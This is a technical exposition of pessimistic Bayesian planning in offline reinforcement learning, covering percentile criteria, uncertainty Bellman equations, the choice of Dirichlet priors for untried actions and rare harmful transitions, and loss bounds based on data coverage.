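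A Dirichlet posterior covers the whole simplex, so a planner that uses its essential infimum values every action by the worst next state, however much data the planner has. This inference from the theorem goes beyond its statement.

To get a useful exact recursion, the planner has to truncate the posterior, for instance to a credible region for each pair. The essential infimum of the truncated posterior is the worst case over that region, and the recursion is the credible-region update. In the example with $s_0$ and $s$, removing the lowest 5% of each posterior gives 0.247 again. The recursion is exact for the truncated problem, but the result depends on where the planner truncates and is still not the 5% quantile of the return.

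### Ways around the theorem

The simplest response is to keep the one-step update and treat its result as a lower bound on the percentile criterion. For planners that use credible regions, Behzadian and colleagues bound how far this robust guarantee can fall short of the best percentile guarantee. They define the span of a state-action pair as the difference between the highest and lowest expected one-step value over its region, and show that the shortfall is at most the largest span divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a span of 0.1 allows a shortfall of up to 1, so the bound is informative only if every pair has a small span, including pairs that a good policy would never use.

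A chained criterion is also harder to interpret, as Benyamine and colleagues point out. Two policies with identical distributions of return can get different chained values if one spreads its uncertainty over more steps.

Planners can also enlarge the state. When the transition probabilities are known, they can optimise a quantile of the random return by adding the current risk level to the state, or CVaR by adding the reward collected so far. Benyamine and colleagues suggest that similar equations may exist for epistemic uncertainty, but do not derive them. The table of values would grow, and the policies would depend on the history.

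A planner can also improve the policy's parameters directly by gradient steps instead of using Bellman equations. It evaluates the policy in a sample of models, estimates how the quantile of the return changes with the parameters, and adjusts them to raise it. This optimizes the right objective, but the search may stop at a local optimum, and a search restricted to stationary policies may miss the best policy.

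Changing the objective from the quantile to an average over bad models makes some problems tractable. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method by Chen and Bowling that draws $N$ models and scores a policy by its average return in the $k$ models where it does worst. A solver for two-player games can optimise this score, which can closely approximate CVaR. For a fixed number of steps, the running time is polynomial in the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps when transitions are uncertain. For the discounted problem, Benyamine and colleagues list the complexity of planning with CVaR as unknown.

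### Propagating variances instead of quantiles

The variances of independent errors add, but their standard deviations and quantiles do not. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue et al., 2017) illustrates this with a choice between a single uncertain reward and a chain of $H$ smaller ones. After $n$ trials, the single reward has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and each reward in the chain has variance $\sigma^2/(Hn)$. The two options have the same total variance, but adding standard deviations makes the chain look $\sqrt H$ times as uncertain as the single reward.

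They studied exploration, where the planner adds a bonus for uncertainty. In their experiment with $H=10$, an agent that added up standard deviations took much longer to discover that the single reward was better. A pessimistic planner that subtracts a standard deviation at each step makes the opposite mistake and avoids long routes even when it has estimated them as well as the short ones.

An uncertainty Bellman equation carries the variance of a fixed policy's value from one state to the next. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, attribute the following version to Zhou and colleagues. For a policy with one action per state and Dirichlet posteriors, it becomes

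$$W(s)=\gamma^2\left[\frac{\text{Var}_{\bar p}(\bar V)}{n+\alpha_0+1}+\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,W(s')\right],$$

where $\bar V$ is the policy's posterior mean value and $\bar p$, $n$ and $\alpha_0$ belong to the action taken in $s$. The first term is the posterior variance of the expected next-state value, and the second carries over the uncertainty about the values of later states. The planner computes $W$ like an ordinary value function and subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{W}$ once, at the starting state.

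If the system never returns to a state and the posteriors are independent, $W$ is an upper bound on the true variance. It is loose because it multiplies the variance of a later state's value by the probability $p$ of reaching that state. A value with weight $p$ contributes only $p^2$ times its variance, which is smaller unless $p$ is 0 or 1. Luis and colleagues subtract a correction for this to get a recursion for the exact variance. In their small example with four possible models, the upper bound is 21.3 and the exact variance is 15.7, so the bound overstates the standard deviation by about 16%.

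The original equation of O'Donoghue and colleagues is much looser. It replaces the variance of the next-state value with the square of the largest possible value, $Q_{\max}^2$, times the sum of $\text{Var}(p_i)/\bar p_i$ over the next states. For a Dirichlet posterior with $K$ possible next states, this product equals

$$Q_{\max}^2\,\frac{K-1}{n+\alpha_0+1}.$$

If values lie between 0 and $Q_{\max}$, their variance is at most $Q_{\max}^2/4$, so the term is at least $4(K-1)$ times too large. With 100 next states, it overstates the local standard deviation by a factor of at least about 20.

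The table applies the three recursions to the return from $s_0$ with action A, whose posterior mean is 0.404.

| Recursion | Standard deviation | Mean minus 1.645 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Upper bound $W$ | 0.075 | 0.281 |
| Exact variance | 0.073 | 0.284 |

The exact 5% quantile is 0.278. The tighter recursions come much closer to it than the chain of quantiles does, but both estimates are slightly too high because the distribution has a longer lower tail than a normal distribution.

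Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combine variance propagation with worst-case planning. They place an L1 ball of fixed radius around the posterior mean of each pair and let $\hat p$ be the worst vector in the ball. Their uncertainty robust Bellman equation is

$$w(s,a)=\nu(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s'}\mathbb E\big[\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,w\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

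written here for a policy with one action per state. The solution is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the robust value. The local term $\nu$ has the same form as in the original equation, with $\hat p$ in place of $p$, so it has the same looseness. Derman and colleagues bound it by $Q_{\max}^2S/n$ and then replace the numerator with a constant to be tuned, which means that $w$ is no longer a calibrated variance.

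They use $w$ to encourage exploration and so offset overly conservative robust planning. An offline planner could reverse the sign and subtract $\sqrt w$ from the robust value, but this would penalise the same uncertainty twice, because the worst-case vector already accounts for it.

All these recursions assume that the system never visits a state twice. O'Donoghue et al. and Luis et al. both note that an MDP with a finite number of steps satisfies this assumption if every state has a separate copy for each time step. But the recursions then treat the copies as independent, which is correct only if the probabilities are resampled rather than static.

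The error can be large. In the Start–End example with $\gamma=0.9$ and a uniform prior, the true standard deviation of the value is 1.86, but the supposed upper bound is 0.61. More data reduces both numbers, but if the observed frequency of staying remains one half, the bound approaches only about 71% of the true standard deviation.

The approximation by Mannor and colleagues handles repeated visits better. The leading term of the variance is

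$$\gamma^2\sum_s d(s)^2\,\text{Var}\big(p_s^\top\hat V\big),$$

where $d(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ from the starting state, $p_s$ is the transition vector for the policy's action there, and $\hat V$ is the policy's value in the mean model. The formula adds up the effects of one pair's error over all visits before squaring, because that error is the same on every visit. It then adds the variances of different pairs, whose errors are independent.

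*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) extends the exact variance recursion to choosing a policy. But maximising the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations leads to the same reversal as the percentile criterion. Action A scores higher than C when starting in $s$ (0.52 against 0.51) but lower when starting in $s_0$ (0.28 against 0.29). A planner that uses this objective therefore has to compare whole policies from the actual starting state instead of choosing the best action state by state.

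## What the prior does where data are thin or missing

The uncertainty radius of a state-action pair depends more on the prior when the pair has few visits, which is also where pessimism matters most. With no visits, the posterior variance of the expected next-state value $p^\top V$ is $\text{Var}_{\bar p}(V)/(\alpha_0+1)$, which depends only on $V$, the prior mean $\bar p$ and the prior mass $\alpha_0$. A large prior mass can therefore make an untried action look well understood. Reducing the mass avoids this, but a small mass nearly rules out a harmful outcome that has not yet been observed.

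### Four standard priors

Planners without specific knowledge usually give every next state the same pseudo-count. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists four such priors from the statistics literature. The table shows them applied to an MDP with 100 states whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Prior | Pseudo-count per state | Prior mass | 5% quantile of $p^\top V$ with no visits | 95% upper limit on an unseen transition after 100 visits |
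|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 100 | 0.45 | 1.5% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 50 | 0.43 | 1.3% |
| Perks | 1/100 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.003% |
| Haldane | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Cautious planning calls for a low quantile for an untried action and a high upper limit on the probability of an unseen transition, but none of the four priors gives both. Haldane's prior is the limit as the pseudo-counts go to zero. It is improper, so a state-action pair with no visits has no posterior distribution.

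### An action that nobody has tried

Values spread evenly over $[0,1]$ have a variance of about 1/12. Under the uniform prior, the standard deviation of $p^\top V$ is therefore $\sqrt{(1/12)/101}=0.029$, and the 5% quantile is about 0.45. The prior mass of 100 acts like 100 observations spread evenly over the states. If 100 real visits then gave the same average, the quantile would rise only from 0.45 to 0.47.

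A pessimistic planner with this prior can choose the untried action over a familiar one. Suppose the familiar action has been tried 1,000 times, with an average next-state value of 0.45 and a similar spread. The familiar action's 5% quantile is 0.44, so the planner picks the untried one. At the stricter level of 0.0002, the planner picks the familiar action, but it still values the untried one at about 0.40, even though that action might always lead to a state worth 0.

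This happens because a density that is flat over transition vectors is not flat over their expected values. In a vector drawn uniformly from the simplex with 100 entries, the largest probability averages about 5%, and the chance that some entry exceeds one half is about $10^{-28}$. The uniform prior thus practically excludes actions with a predictable outcome, which are common in real systems. With only two next states, worth 0 and 1, the same prior gives a 5% quantile of 0.05 for the expected value. Bernard notes more generally that uniform and Jeffreys priors on a long list of values are highly informative about the mean.

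The prior can also outweigh unfavorable data. If all 100 visits to a state-action pair ended in the worst state, which has value 0, the uniform prior would still give a 5% quantile of about 0.21.

*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives a more extreme example, with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. Under the Jeffreys prior, these two categories together get a posterior mean probability of 4/503, or 0.8%, because the other 998 categories contribute 499 pseudo-counts. If the categories were next states in a planning problem, with the two observed states worth 0 and all the others worth 1, the 5% quantile of $p^\top V$ would be 0.985, even though all three visits led to states worth 0.

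Berger and colleagues recommend a pseudo-count of about one divided by the number of categories, the Perks prior. With this prior, the two observed categories in their example get 75% of the probability, and the quantile in the planning version falls to 0.017. For the untried action in the MDP with 100 states, the standard deviation rises from 0.029 to 0.20 and the 5% quantile drops to 0.16.

Whether 0.16 is low enough depends on how a planner should treat untried actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic algorithms as defaulting to low values wherever the data are weak, even if the true value might be high. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a Bayesian planner should treat unseen actions as uncertain, not as inherently bad. The Perks prior fits the second description, while the uniform prior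 fits neither because it treats an untried action as reliably average.

### A harmful transition that has not happened yet

Suppose the dataset contains $n$ visits to a state-action pair, and none of them led to a certain harmful state. If that state has pseudo-count $a$, the posterior for its probability is $\text{Beta}(a,\,n+\alpha_0-a)$. When $n$ is large compared with the prior mass, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$ for $a=1$, $1.9/n$ for $a=1/2$ and $0.6/n$ for $a=0.1$. With the Perks prior and 100 states, $a$ is 0.01 and the upper limit is $0.0034/n$, and it falls to zero as the prior approaches Haldane's.

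*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares such posterior limits with the rule of three, which gives $3/n$ as the classical 95% upper confidence limit for the probability of an event that has not occurred in $n$ trials. In an MDP with 100 states, the uniform prior's limit for a transition not seen in 100 visits is 1.5% instead of 3%, because the prior adds 99 imagined transitions to other states.

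These differences can change the planner's choice. Suppose the harmful state has value −100, every other next state has value 1, and a safe alternative has value 0. The risky action is then better than the safe one if the probability of harm is below about 1%. After 100 visits without harm, the 5% quantile of the risky action's value is about −0.5 under the uniform prior and 0.997 under the Perks prior. A planner that uses this quantile therefore rejects the action under the uniform prior but accepts it under the Perks prior, which gives almost the same value as if harm were impossible.

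The protection a prior gives depends on its total pseudo-count across all harmful states. If ten of the 100 states were equally harmful, the Perks prior would give them a total pseudo-count of 0.1 and a limit of about $0.6/n$ on their combined probability. The protection is weakest when only a single rare state is harmful.

Very small pseudo-counts also make the planner learn too much from a single visit. With a prior mass of 0.1 spread over the 100 states, one visit that ends in the best state raises the 5% quantile of $p^\top V$ to about 0.7. Bernard calls Haldane's prior "too data-glued" for this reason. Under that prior, a single observation makes the observed outcome certain, so the planner again tends to overrate actions with a few lucky records, as it does with the plug-in model.

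Statisticians disagree about which prior to use by default, and the two sides focus on different cases. Berger and colleagues were worried about having many categories and little data, and *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) agrees that Jeffreys' weight of one half is too large in that case. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, objects that Berger and colleagues' prior is inadequate when some counts are zero, and sees no need to depart from the uniform prior. A planner with 100 states and a few visits per pair has both problems, so no symmetric pseudo-count is adequate.

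### An imagined visit to the worst state

An offline planner can drop the symmetry and put all its prior mass on the state with the lowest value. One imagined transition to that state makes an untried action look as bad as possible. Tiapkin and colleagues do the opposite to encourage exploration. They add an artificial state with a higher reward than any real state, and start every state-action pair with $n_0$ imagined transitions to it and none to any real state. An untried action then looks excellent, so the agent tries it.

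For an untried state-action pair, the only state with a positive count is the worst one, so $p^\top V$ equals the lowest value in $V$. If a harmful state is the worst one, the 95% limit on the probability of an unseen transition to it is about $3/n$, regardless of the number of other states. In the example with the state worth −100, the 5% quantile becomes about −2, so the planner rejects the action. In the opening example, the posteriors are Beta(60, 41) for action A and Beta(3, 2) for action B, with 5% quantiles of 0.51 and 0.25. Value iteration still converges, for the same reasons as with the ordinary quantile update.

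With one extra count on a state of the lowest value, a low quantile of $p^\top V$ is a valid lower confidence bound on the true mean for every sample size and every true distribution, whether or not one believes the prior (Abraham, 2026, *Exact, narrow and fast*). Norbert Gaffke conjectured in 2005 that a test built this way is valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. With two outcomes, the bound is the classical Clopper–Pearson bound. The theorem requires $V$ to be fixed in advance, but a planner computes $V$ from the same data, so a frequentist guarantee for the whole plan requires further work.

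Symmetric priors have no such guarantee. Abraham enumerated every possible sample of size 5, 10 and 30 for outcomes with values 0, 1/2 and 1. For some true distributions, the 95% interval from the Jeffreys prior never contained the mean. This happens, for example, when the worst outcome always occurs. The Jeffreys posterior gives the other outcomes some probability whatever the data, so the interval's lower limit is always above the true mean. The error is tiny with three outcomes and 30 observations, but it can become large, as in the example with 100 visits and a quantile of 0.21.

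The guarantee makes the interval somewhat less precise. In Abraham's comparison, Gaffke's two-sided interval was on average 25% wider than the Jeffreys interval with 10 observations and 15% wider with 30. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that the extra width becomes negligible in large samples. According to *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026), no other valid lower bound that ranks the possible samples in the same order can improve on Gaffke's.

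One imagined visit is enough for this theorem. The exploration result of Tiapkin and colleagues uses an $n_0$ that grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes and exceeds 100 for 1,000 episodes. Using so large a value in an offline planner would be a mistake, because 100 imagined bad outcomes would outweigh the real data for most state-action pairs.

Even one imagined visit can greatly lower a state's estimated value over a long horizon. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step and the system stayed there in all 100 recorded visits. If the system truly never leaves, the state's value is 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. One imagined transition to a final state with zero value lowers the posterior mean probability of staying to 100/101, and the mean model's value falls to about 50. The 5% quantile update gives about 25. These lower values are reasonable given the data, because 100 visits can't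 rule out a 3% chance of moving to the final state at each step. But if that transition is known to be impossible, the prior should exclude it.

The construction is also open to an objection of principle, because it no longer expresses a belief. Nobody thinks that an untried action is certain to lead to the worst state. Tiapkin and colleagues call their version a surrogate model and use it only as a tool. Under a genuine prior of this kind, a transition to any other state would have probability zero, and Bayes' rule could not update on it when it happened. A planner that uses the method can no longer interpret the quantile as a posterior probability and relies on the frequentist theorem instead.

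Winkler and colleagues oppose building any caution into the inputs of an analysis. Their example is a newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper 95% limit on the false-positive rate puts the chance that the baby is ill at about 2%, while the posterior mean, which they recommend, gives about 5%. Being cautious about the test therefore makes the disease look less likely. The planner's imagined visit avoids this reversal because it goes to the state that is worst under the current $V$, so it can never raise the estimated value.

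### Fewer possible next states

Many actions can lead to only a few states. If those states are known, the prior can give each of them a pseudo-count of 1 and all the others 0. For an untried action with three possible next states, worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the 5% quantile is then 0.16, the same as under the Perks prior with 100 states. Unlike the Perks prior, this one still allows an unseen but possible transition a probability of up to about $3/n$. It works well in both hard cases if the list of next states is right.

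The list may come from knowledge of the system. In Petrik and Russell's inventory problem, for example, stock cannot rise unless someone orders more. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that the possible transitions are known in advance, though not their probabilities.

Taking the list of possible transitions from the dataset is riskier. To make a frequentist region less conservative, Petrik and Russell do this for one of the baselines in their experiments, treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. But a transition with a true probability of 1% is absent from 100 visits about 37% of the time, and the planner would then have no protection against it, as with the Haldane prior.

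### Learning the prior from other pairs

A hierarchical model treats the pseudo-count as unknown and estimates it from the data. Berger and colleagues apply this to their 1,000 categories by giving each the same pseudo-count $a$ and finding the value of $a$ that makes the three observations most probable. That value is about $\sqrt2/1000$, for a total mass of 1.4. It is this small because two of the three observations fell in the same category, which would be unlikely if the probabilities were nearly equal. They prefer a full prior on $a$ to this single estimate, because for some data no value of $a$ maximizes the probability.

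An untried pair has no observations to learn $a$ from, but a planner can share $a$ across pairs. If the well-visited actions in an MDP mostly lead to two or three states each, the shared $a$ will be small, and the untried actions will get a correspondingly wide radius. However, sharing makes the posteriors of different pairs dependent, and the planner can compute an exact worst case pair by pair only if they are independent. Fixing $a$ at its estimated value restores independence but leaves out the uncertainty about $a$. Sharing also doesn't help with the unseen harmful state, where the problem is a small pseudo-count.

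A domain model replaces the Dirichlet. Petrik and Russell tested such models for inventory and population growth. In their inventory problem, demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only its mean is unknown, so a few data points give a narrow posterior. They set the prior mean to 3. Protection against unseen outcomes now comes from the shape of the assumed distribution. If the mean is known to be 3, demand of 8 or more has a probability of about three in ten million. A planner using this model would ignore the possibility of a sudden surge, whichever quantile is chosen.

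### Sets of priors

Another response to the disagreement among priors is to use many at once. The statistician Peter Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model in 1996. It consists of all Dirichlet priors with a fixed total mass $s$, whatever their means. Updating each one gives a set of posteriors. For an outcome with $n_i$ occurrences in $n$ trials, the posterior mean probability ranges over

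$$\left[\frac{n_i}{n+s},\ \frac{n_i+s}{n+s}\right].$$

The width of this interval is $s/(n+s)$. For an untried action the width is 1, so the interval allows any probability from 0 to 1. Splitting or merging the other outcomes doesn't change the interval, whereas estimates under the uniform prior differ between 3 and 100 next states.

Bernard shows that, among the priors in Walley's model, the one that puts all $s$ pseudo-counts on the worst state gives the lowest posterior mean for the expected next-state value. It also gives the lowest quantile. With $s=1$, this prior is equivalent to the imagined visit to the worst state, which therefore has a Bayesian interpretation as the least favourable of a set of reasonable priors.

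The interval's width measures only how far the priors disagree and leaves out sampling error. Suppose action A succeeded 60 times in 100. With $s=1$, the posterior mean of its success probability lies between 0.594 and 0.604, an interval about 0.01 wide, but the posterior standard deviation is nearly 0.05. For action B, with 3 successes in 4 trials, the lower bound on the posterior mean is 0.60. A planner that ranked actions by these lower bounds would choose B over A and repeat the plug-in model's mistake. To account for sampling error, the planner has to use a low quantile under the least favourable prior. The 5% quantile is 0.51 for A and 0.25 for B.

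The estimated probability of a rare harmful transition can depend on the prior even after many visits to the state-action pair. Bernard considers an event that has not occurred in 100 trials and asks whether its probability is below 0.1%. With $s=1$, the posterior probability of this hypothesis ranges from about 10% to 100%, depending on the prior. Bernard uses the example to reject the common claim that all standard priors lead to similar conclusions once $n$ is large.

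Bernard suggests $s=1$ or $s=2$. Setting $s=1$ is enough to include the classical confidence limits for two outcomes, and there are arguments for $s=2$ when a mean depends on many possible values. The choice of $s$ was still open when Bernard wrote. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that the model with $s=2$ learns too fast from zero counts, and recommends using prior knowledge to limit both the means and the masses in the set.

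### Informative priors, right and wrong

Winkler and colleagues go further and argue that when the data can't settle the matter and supposedly neutral priors disagree, the planner should use a prior based on existing knowledge. They discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But the old agent causes a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a symmetric prior on the risk puts half its probability on values above 50%, which no doctor would believe.

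The chosen prior is a Beta distribution with a total mass of only 28. Its mean is 0.15%, and it gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%.

If the new agent resembles the old one, this is a far better estimate than 1.8%. But reaching a limit of 0.11% by the rule of three would take about 2,700 patients without a reaction. The prior formally counts as 28 patients but has replaced about 2,500, because it assigns only 0.042 pseudo-counts to the reaction. This is dangerous because, if the true risk were 1%, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients, and the planner's limit would then be nine times too low. The prior mass is therefore a poor guide to how much a prior affects the estimated risk of rare events.

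A confident prior with a wrong mean removes the protection that pessimism provides. Suppose the prior for an untried action has a mass of 1,000 and a mean success probability of 0.8. The 5% quantile is about 0.78, so the pessimistic planner deducts almost nothing. If the action actually succeeds 30% of the time, it takes 1,000 visits to bring the posterior mean down to 0.55, and an offline planner may have no visits at all. A planner choosing among many untried actions will tend to pick the one with the most overoptimistic prior, just as the plug-in planner picks the action with the luckiest records.

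Sets of priors can soften this when there are some data. Suilen and colleagues give each transition probability a prior interval and a range of prior masses, and the interval can widen again if the observations contradict it. Suppose experts put the probability of a harmful transition between 0.1% and 1%, and the planner allows prior masses from 10 to 1,000. If the transition occurs 10 times in 100 visits, the posterior mean ranges from 1.0% to 9.2%, a wider interval than the experts gave. A single prior with a mean of 0.1% and a mass of 1,000 would have given 1.0% and a small radius, with no sign of the conflict.

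The experts' interval widens only if observations disagree with the prior, and an untried state-action pair has no observations. For such a pair, the planner has to either rely on that interval or assume a transition to the worst state. Petrik and Russell name two drawbacks of their Bayesian methods, the need for a prior and the computing time.

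## How data coverage determines the loss of the chosen policy

Pessimistic planning computes a value that the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ probably matches or exceeds, but this value doesn't show how much better the best policy would have been. That difference is the loss, $V^*(s_0)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, $V^*$ is the value of the best policy under the true transition probabilities, and $V^{\hat\pi}$ is the true value of $\hat\pi$. A bound on the loss depends mainly on how well the dataset covers the state-action pairs that the optimal policy uses.

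### From radii to loss

Suppose the radius $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the estimation error at every state-action pair. Then the pessimistic estimate of the expected next-state value is never too high, and it is at most $2u(s,a)$ too low. Let $\hat V$ be the value function that the pessimistic iteration converges to. Since no one-step estimate is too high, $\hat V\le V^{\hat\pi}$, so the loss is at most $V^*(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)$.

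To bound this gap, take any state $s$ and let $a^*$ be the optimal policy's action there, with true transition vector $p$. The planner takes a maximum over actions, so $\hat V(s)$ is at least the value it computes for $a^*$:

$$\hat V(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a^*)+\gamma\big(p^\top\hat V-2u(s,a^*)\big)$$

The true optimal value is $V^*(s)=r(s,a^*)+\gamma p^\top V^*$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V^*(s)-\hat V(s)\ \le\ 2\gamma\,u(s,a^*)+\gamma\,p^\top(V^*-\hat V).$$

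The gap in one state is therefore at most $2\gamma u$ plus the discounted average gap in the next states. Applying this again at each later step of the optimal policy gives the standard bound:

$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\,u\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)$$

Here $d^*(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ is the share of its discounted time that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends in $s$. These shares add up to one, so the weighted sum is the average radius along the optimal policy's path. Jin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for problems with a fixed number of steps.

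### Pairs that the optimal policy never uses

A state-action pair that the optimal policy never uses has no weight in this average, however large its radius. If the dataset barely covers such a pair, the planner gives it a low value and avoids it. This doesn't increase the loss, because the optimal policy avoids the pair too.

The plug-in model has no such protection, because its policy may go to any pair whose value it overestimates. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, bound its loss by

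$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}e(s,a),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $e(s,a)$ limits the L1 error of the estimated transition vector. They also study a robust planner that maximises its worst-case improvement over an existing baseline policy. In that planner's bound, two averages replace the maximum, one over the optimal policy's visits and one over the baseline's.

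Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $e=0.01$ everywhere except at one pair with no data, where the L1 error can be as large as 2. The plug-in bound is 360, although no policy can lose more than 20. The robust planner's bound is 3.6 if neither the optimal policy nor the baseline uses the unvisited pair.

### Single-policy concentrability

To express the loss in terms of the dataset's size, let $N$ be the number of records and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of them that falls on each pair on average. The single-policy concentrability coefficient compares these shares with the optimal policy's visits:

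$$C^*=\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s,\pi^*(s))}$$

The data don't need to cover states that the optimal policy never visits. The coefficient is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the data have the same distribution as the optimal policy's visits. It is infinite if the optimal policy uses a state-action pair that the data collector never tries.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the standard deviation of the next-state value is at most half that range. A radius of $k$ standard errors is then at most $k/(2(1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$. We substitute $n\approx N\mu(s,a)$, which is reasonable if the expected counts are not tiny, and get

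$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N}\sum_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\sqrt{\mu(s,\pi^*(s))}}.$$

Each term in the sum is the product of $\sqrt{d^*}$ and $\sqrt{d^*/\mu}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most $\sqrt{\sum_s d^*}\,\sqrt{\sum_s d^*/\mu}$. The first factor is 1. The second is at most $\sqrt{SC^*}$, because each of the $S$ ratios is at most $C^*$. The result is

$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{N}}.$$

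One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the size of the values, and the other comes from the number of steps over which errors accumulate. With $\gamma=0.9$, $S=50$, $C^*=2$ and $k=3$, a million records give a bound of 2.7, compared with a largest possible value of 10. Reducing the bound to 1 takes about 7.3 million records.

A radius that uses the actual variance of the next-state value gives a tighter bound over long horizons. If $V$ is the optimal policy's value function, the average of this variance over that policy's visits is at most $2/(\gamma^2(1-\gamma))$ instead of $1/(4(1-\gamma)^2)$. The horizon factor then falls from $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ to $(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}$. With the constants from this argument, the bound hardly changes at $\gamma=0.9$ but shrinks by a factor of about 3.5 at $\gamma=0.99$.

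The planner uses $\hat V$, which differs from the optimal policy's value function and depends on the same data. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) reach the better rate despite this and show that it is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

Li and colleagues also replace $C^*$ with a clipped coefficient, which is never larger. It caps the optimal policy's share of visits at $1/S$:

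$$C^*_{\text{clipped}}=\max_s\frac{\min\{d^*(s),\,1/S\}}{\mu(s,\pi^*(s))}$$

Suppose the optimal policy spends 90.1% of its time in one of 100 states and 0.1% in each of the others, while the data are spread equally over the 100 state-action pairs it uses. The unclipped coefficient is 90.1, because the state it visits most has only 1% of the records, while the clipped coefficient is 1. But 1% of the records may be plenty to estimate one transition vector.

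The sum $\sum_s d^*/\mu$ in the derivation is at most $2S\,C^*_{\text{clipped}}$. States with $d^*\le 1/S$ contribute at most $C^*_{\text{clipped}}$ each, so together they contribute at most $S\,C^*_{\text{clipped}}$. The other states have $1/\mu\le S\,C^*_{\text{clipped}}$, and their $d^*$ values sum to at most one, so they also contribute at most $S\,C^*_{\text{clipped}}$ in total. In the example, the sum is 100, while the clipped coefficient gives a bound of 200 and the unclipped one gives 9,010.

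### Two datasets of equal size

Suppose a planner makes one decision for each customer, and customers come in ten equally common types. For every type, the good action succeeds 70% of the time and the other action 50% of the time. Two firms each have 1,000 records, 100 for each type. The first firm has always used the good action, while the second has used it only twice for each type. In the table, the observed successes match the true rates as closely as possible, so the second firm has seen the good action succeed in one of its two trials for each type. The table uses a flat prior and the 5% quantile update.

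| For each customer type | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the good action | 100 | 2 |
| Trials of the other action | 0 | 98 |
| $C^*$ | 1 | 50 |
| 5% quantile for the good action | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 5% quantile for the other action | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Planner's choice | good | other |
| Loss per decision | 0 | 0.2 |

The first dataset has no records for half of the pairs, yet the planner finds the optimal policy. The second covers every pair, but the planner chooses the worse action. It would have done so even if both trials of the good action had succeeded, because that action's quantile would have been 0.37, still below 0.42.

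### What changes with a posterior radius

A posterior radius uses $n+\alpha_0+1$ in place of $n$, which amounts to adding $(\alpha_0+1)/N$ to each $\mu(s,a)$ in the bound. The bound is then finite even if $C^*$ is infinite, but the term for an untried pair is finite only because of the prior.

A Bayesian analysis also conditions on the actual counts, so the planner no longer needs to approximate them by $N\mu$. The optimal policy is still unknown and varies across the MDPs possible under the posterior, so an untried state-action pair is weighted by the posterior probability that the optimal policy uses it.

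In the first dataset, the posterior gives a 30% chance that the untried action is better than the good one. The posterior mean loss from choosing the good action is about 0.05 per decision, although the true loss is 0. In the second dataset, the posterior mean loss from choosing the other action is about 0.10, while the true loss is 0.2. For a larger MDP, a planner can estimate the posterior mean loss by drawing complete models from the posterior, solving each one, subtracting the chosen policy's value in that model from the optimal value, and averaging the differences. This average does not guarantee anything about the loss in the true MDP.

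A bound on the loss also requires the upper tail of the posterior. The planner loses value when the optimal policy's actions are much better than their low estimates, and the upper tail limits how much better they can be.

Lobo and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the quantile update. They compare the planner's computed guarantee $\hat\rho$ with $\rho^*$, the best guarantee that any policy achieves under the percentile criterion. With $\beta=\delta/S$, and with rewards that depend only on the state and action, their theorem becomes

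$$\rho^*-\hat\rho\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\Big(q_{1-(1-\delta)/S}\big(p^\top\hat V\big)-q_{\delta/S}\big(p^\top\hat V\big)\Big),$$

where $q_x$ is the posterior quantile at level $x$.

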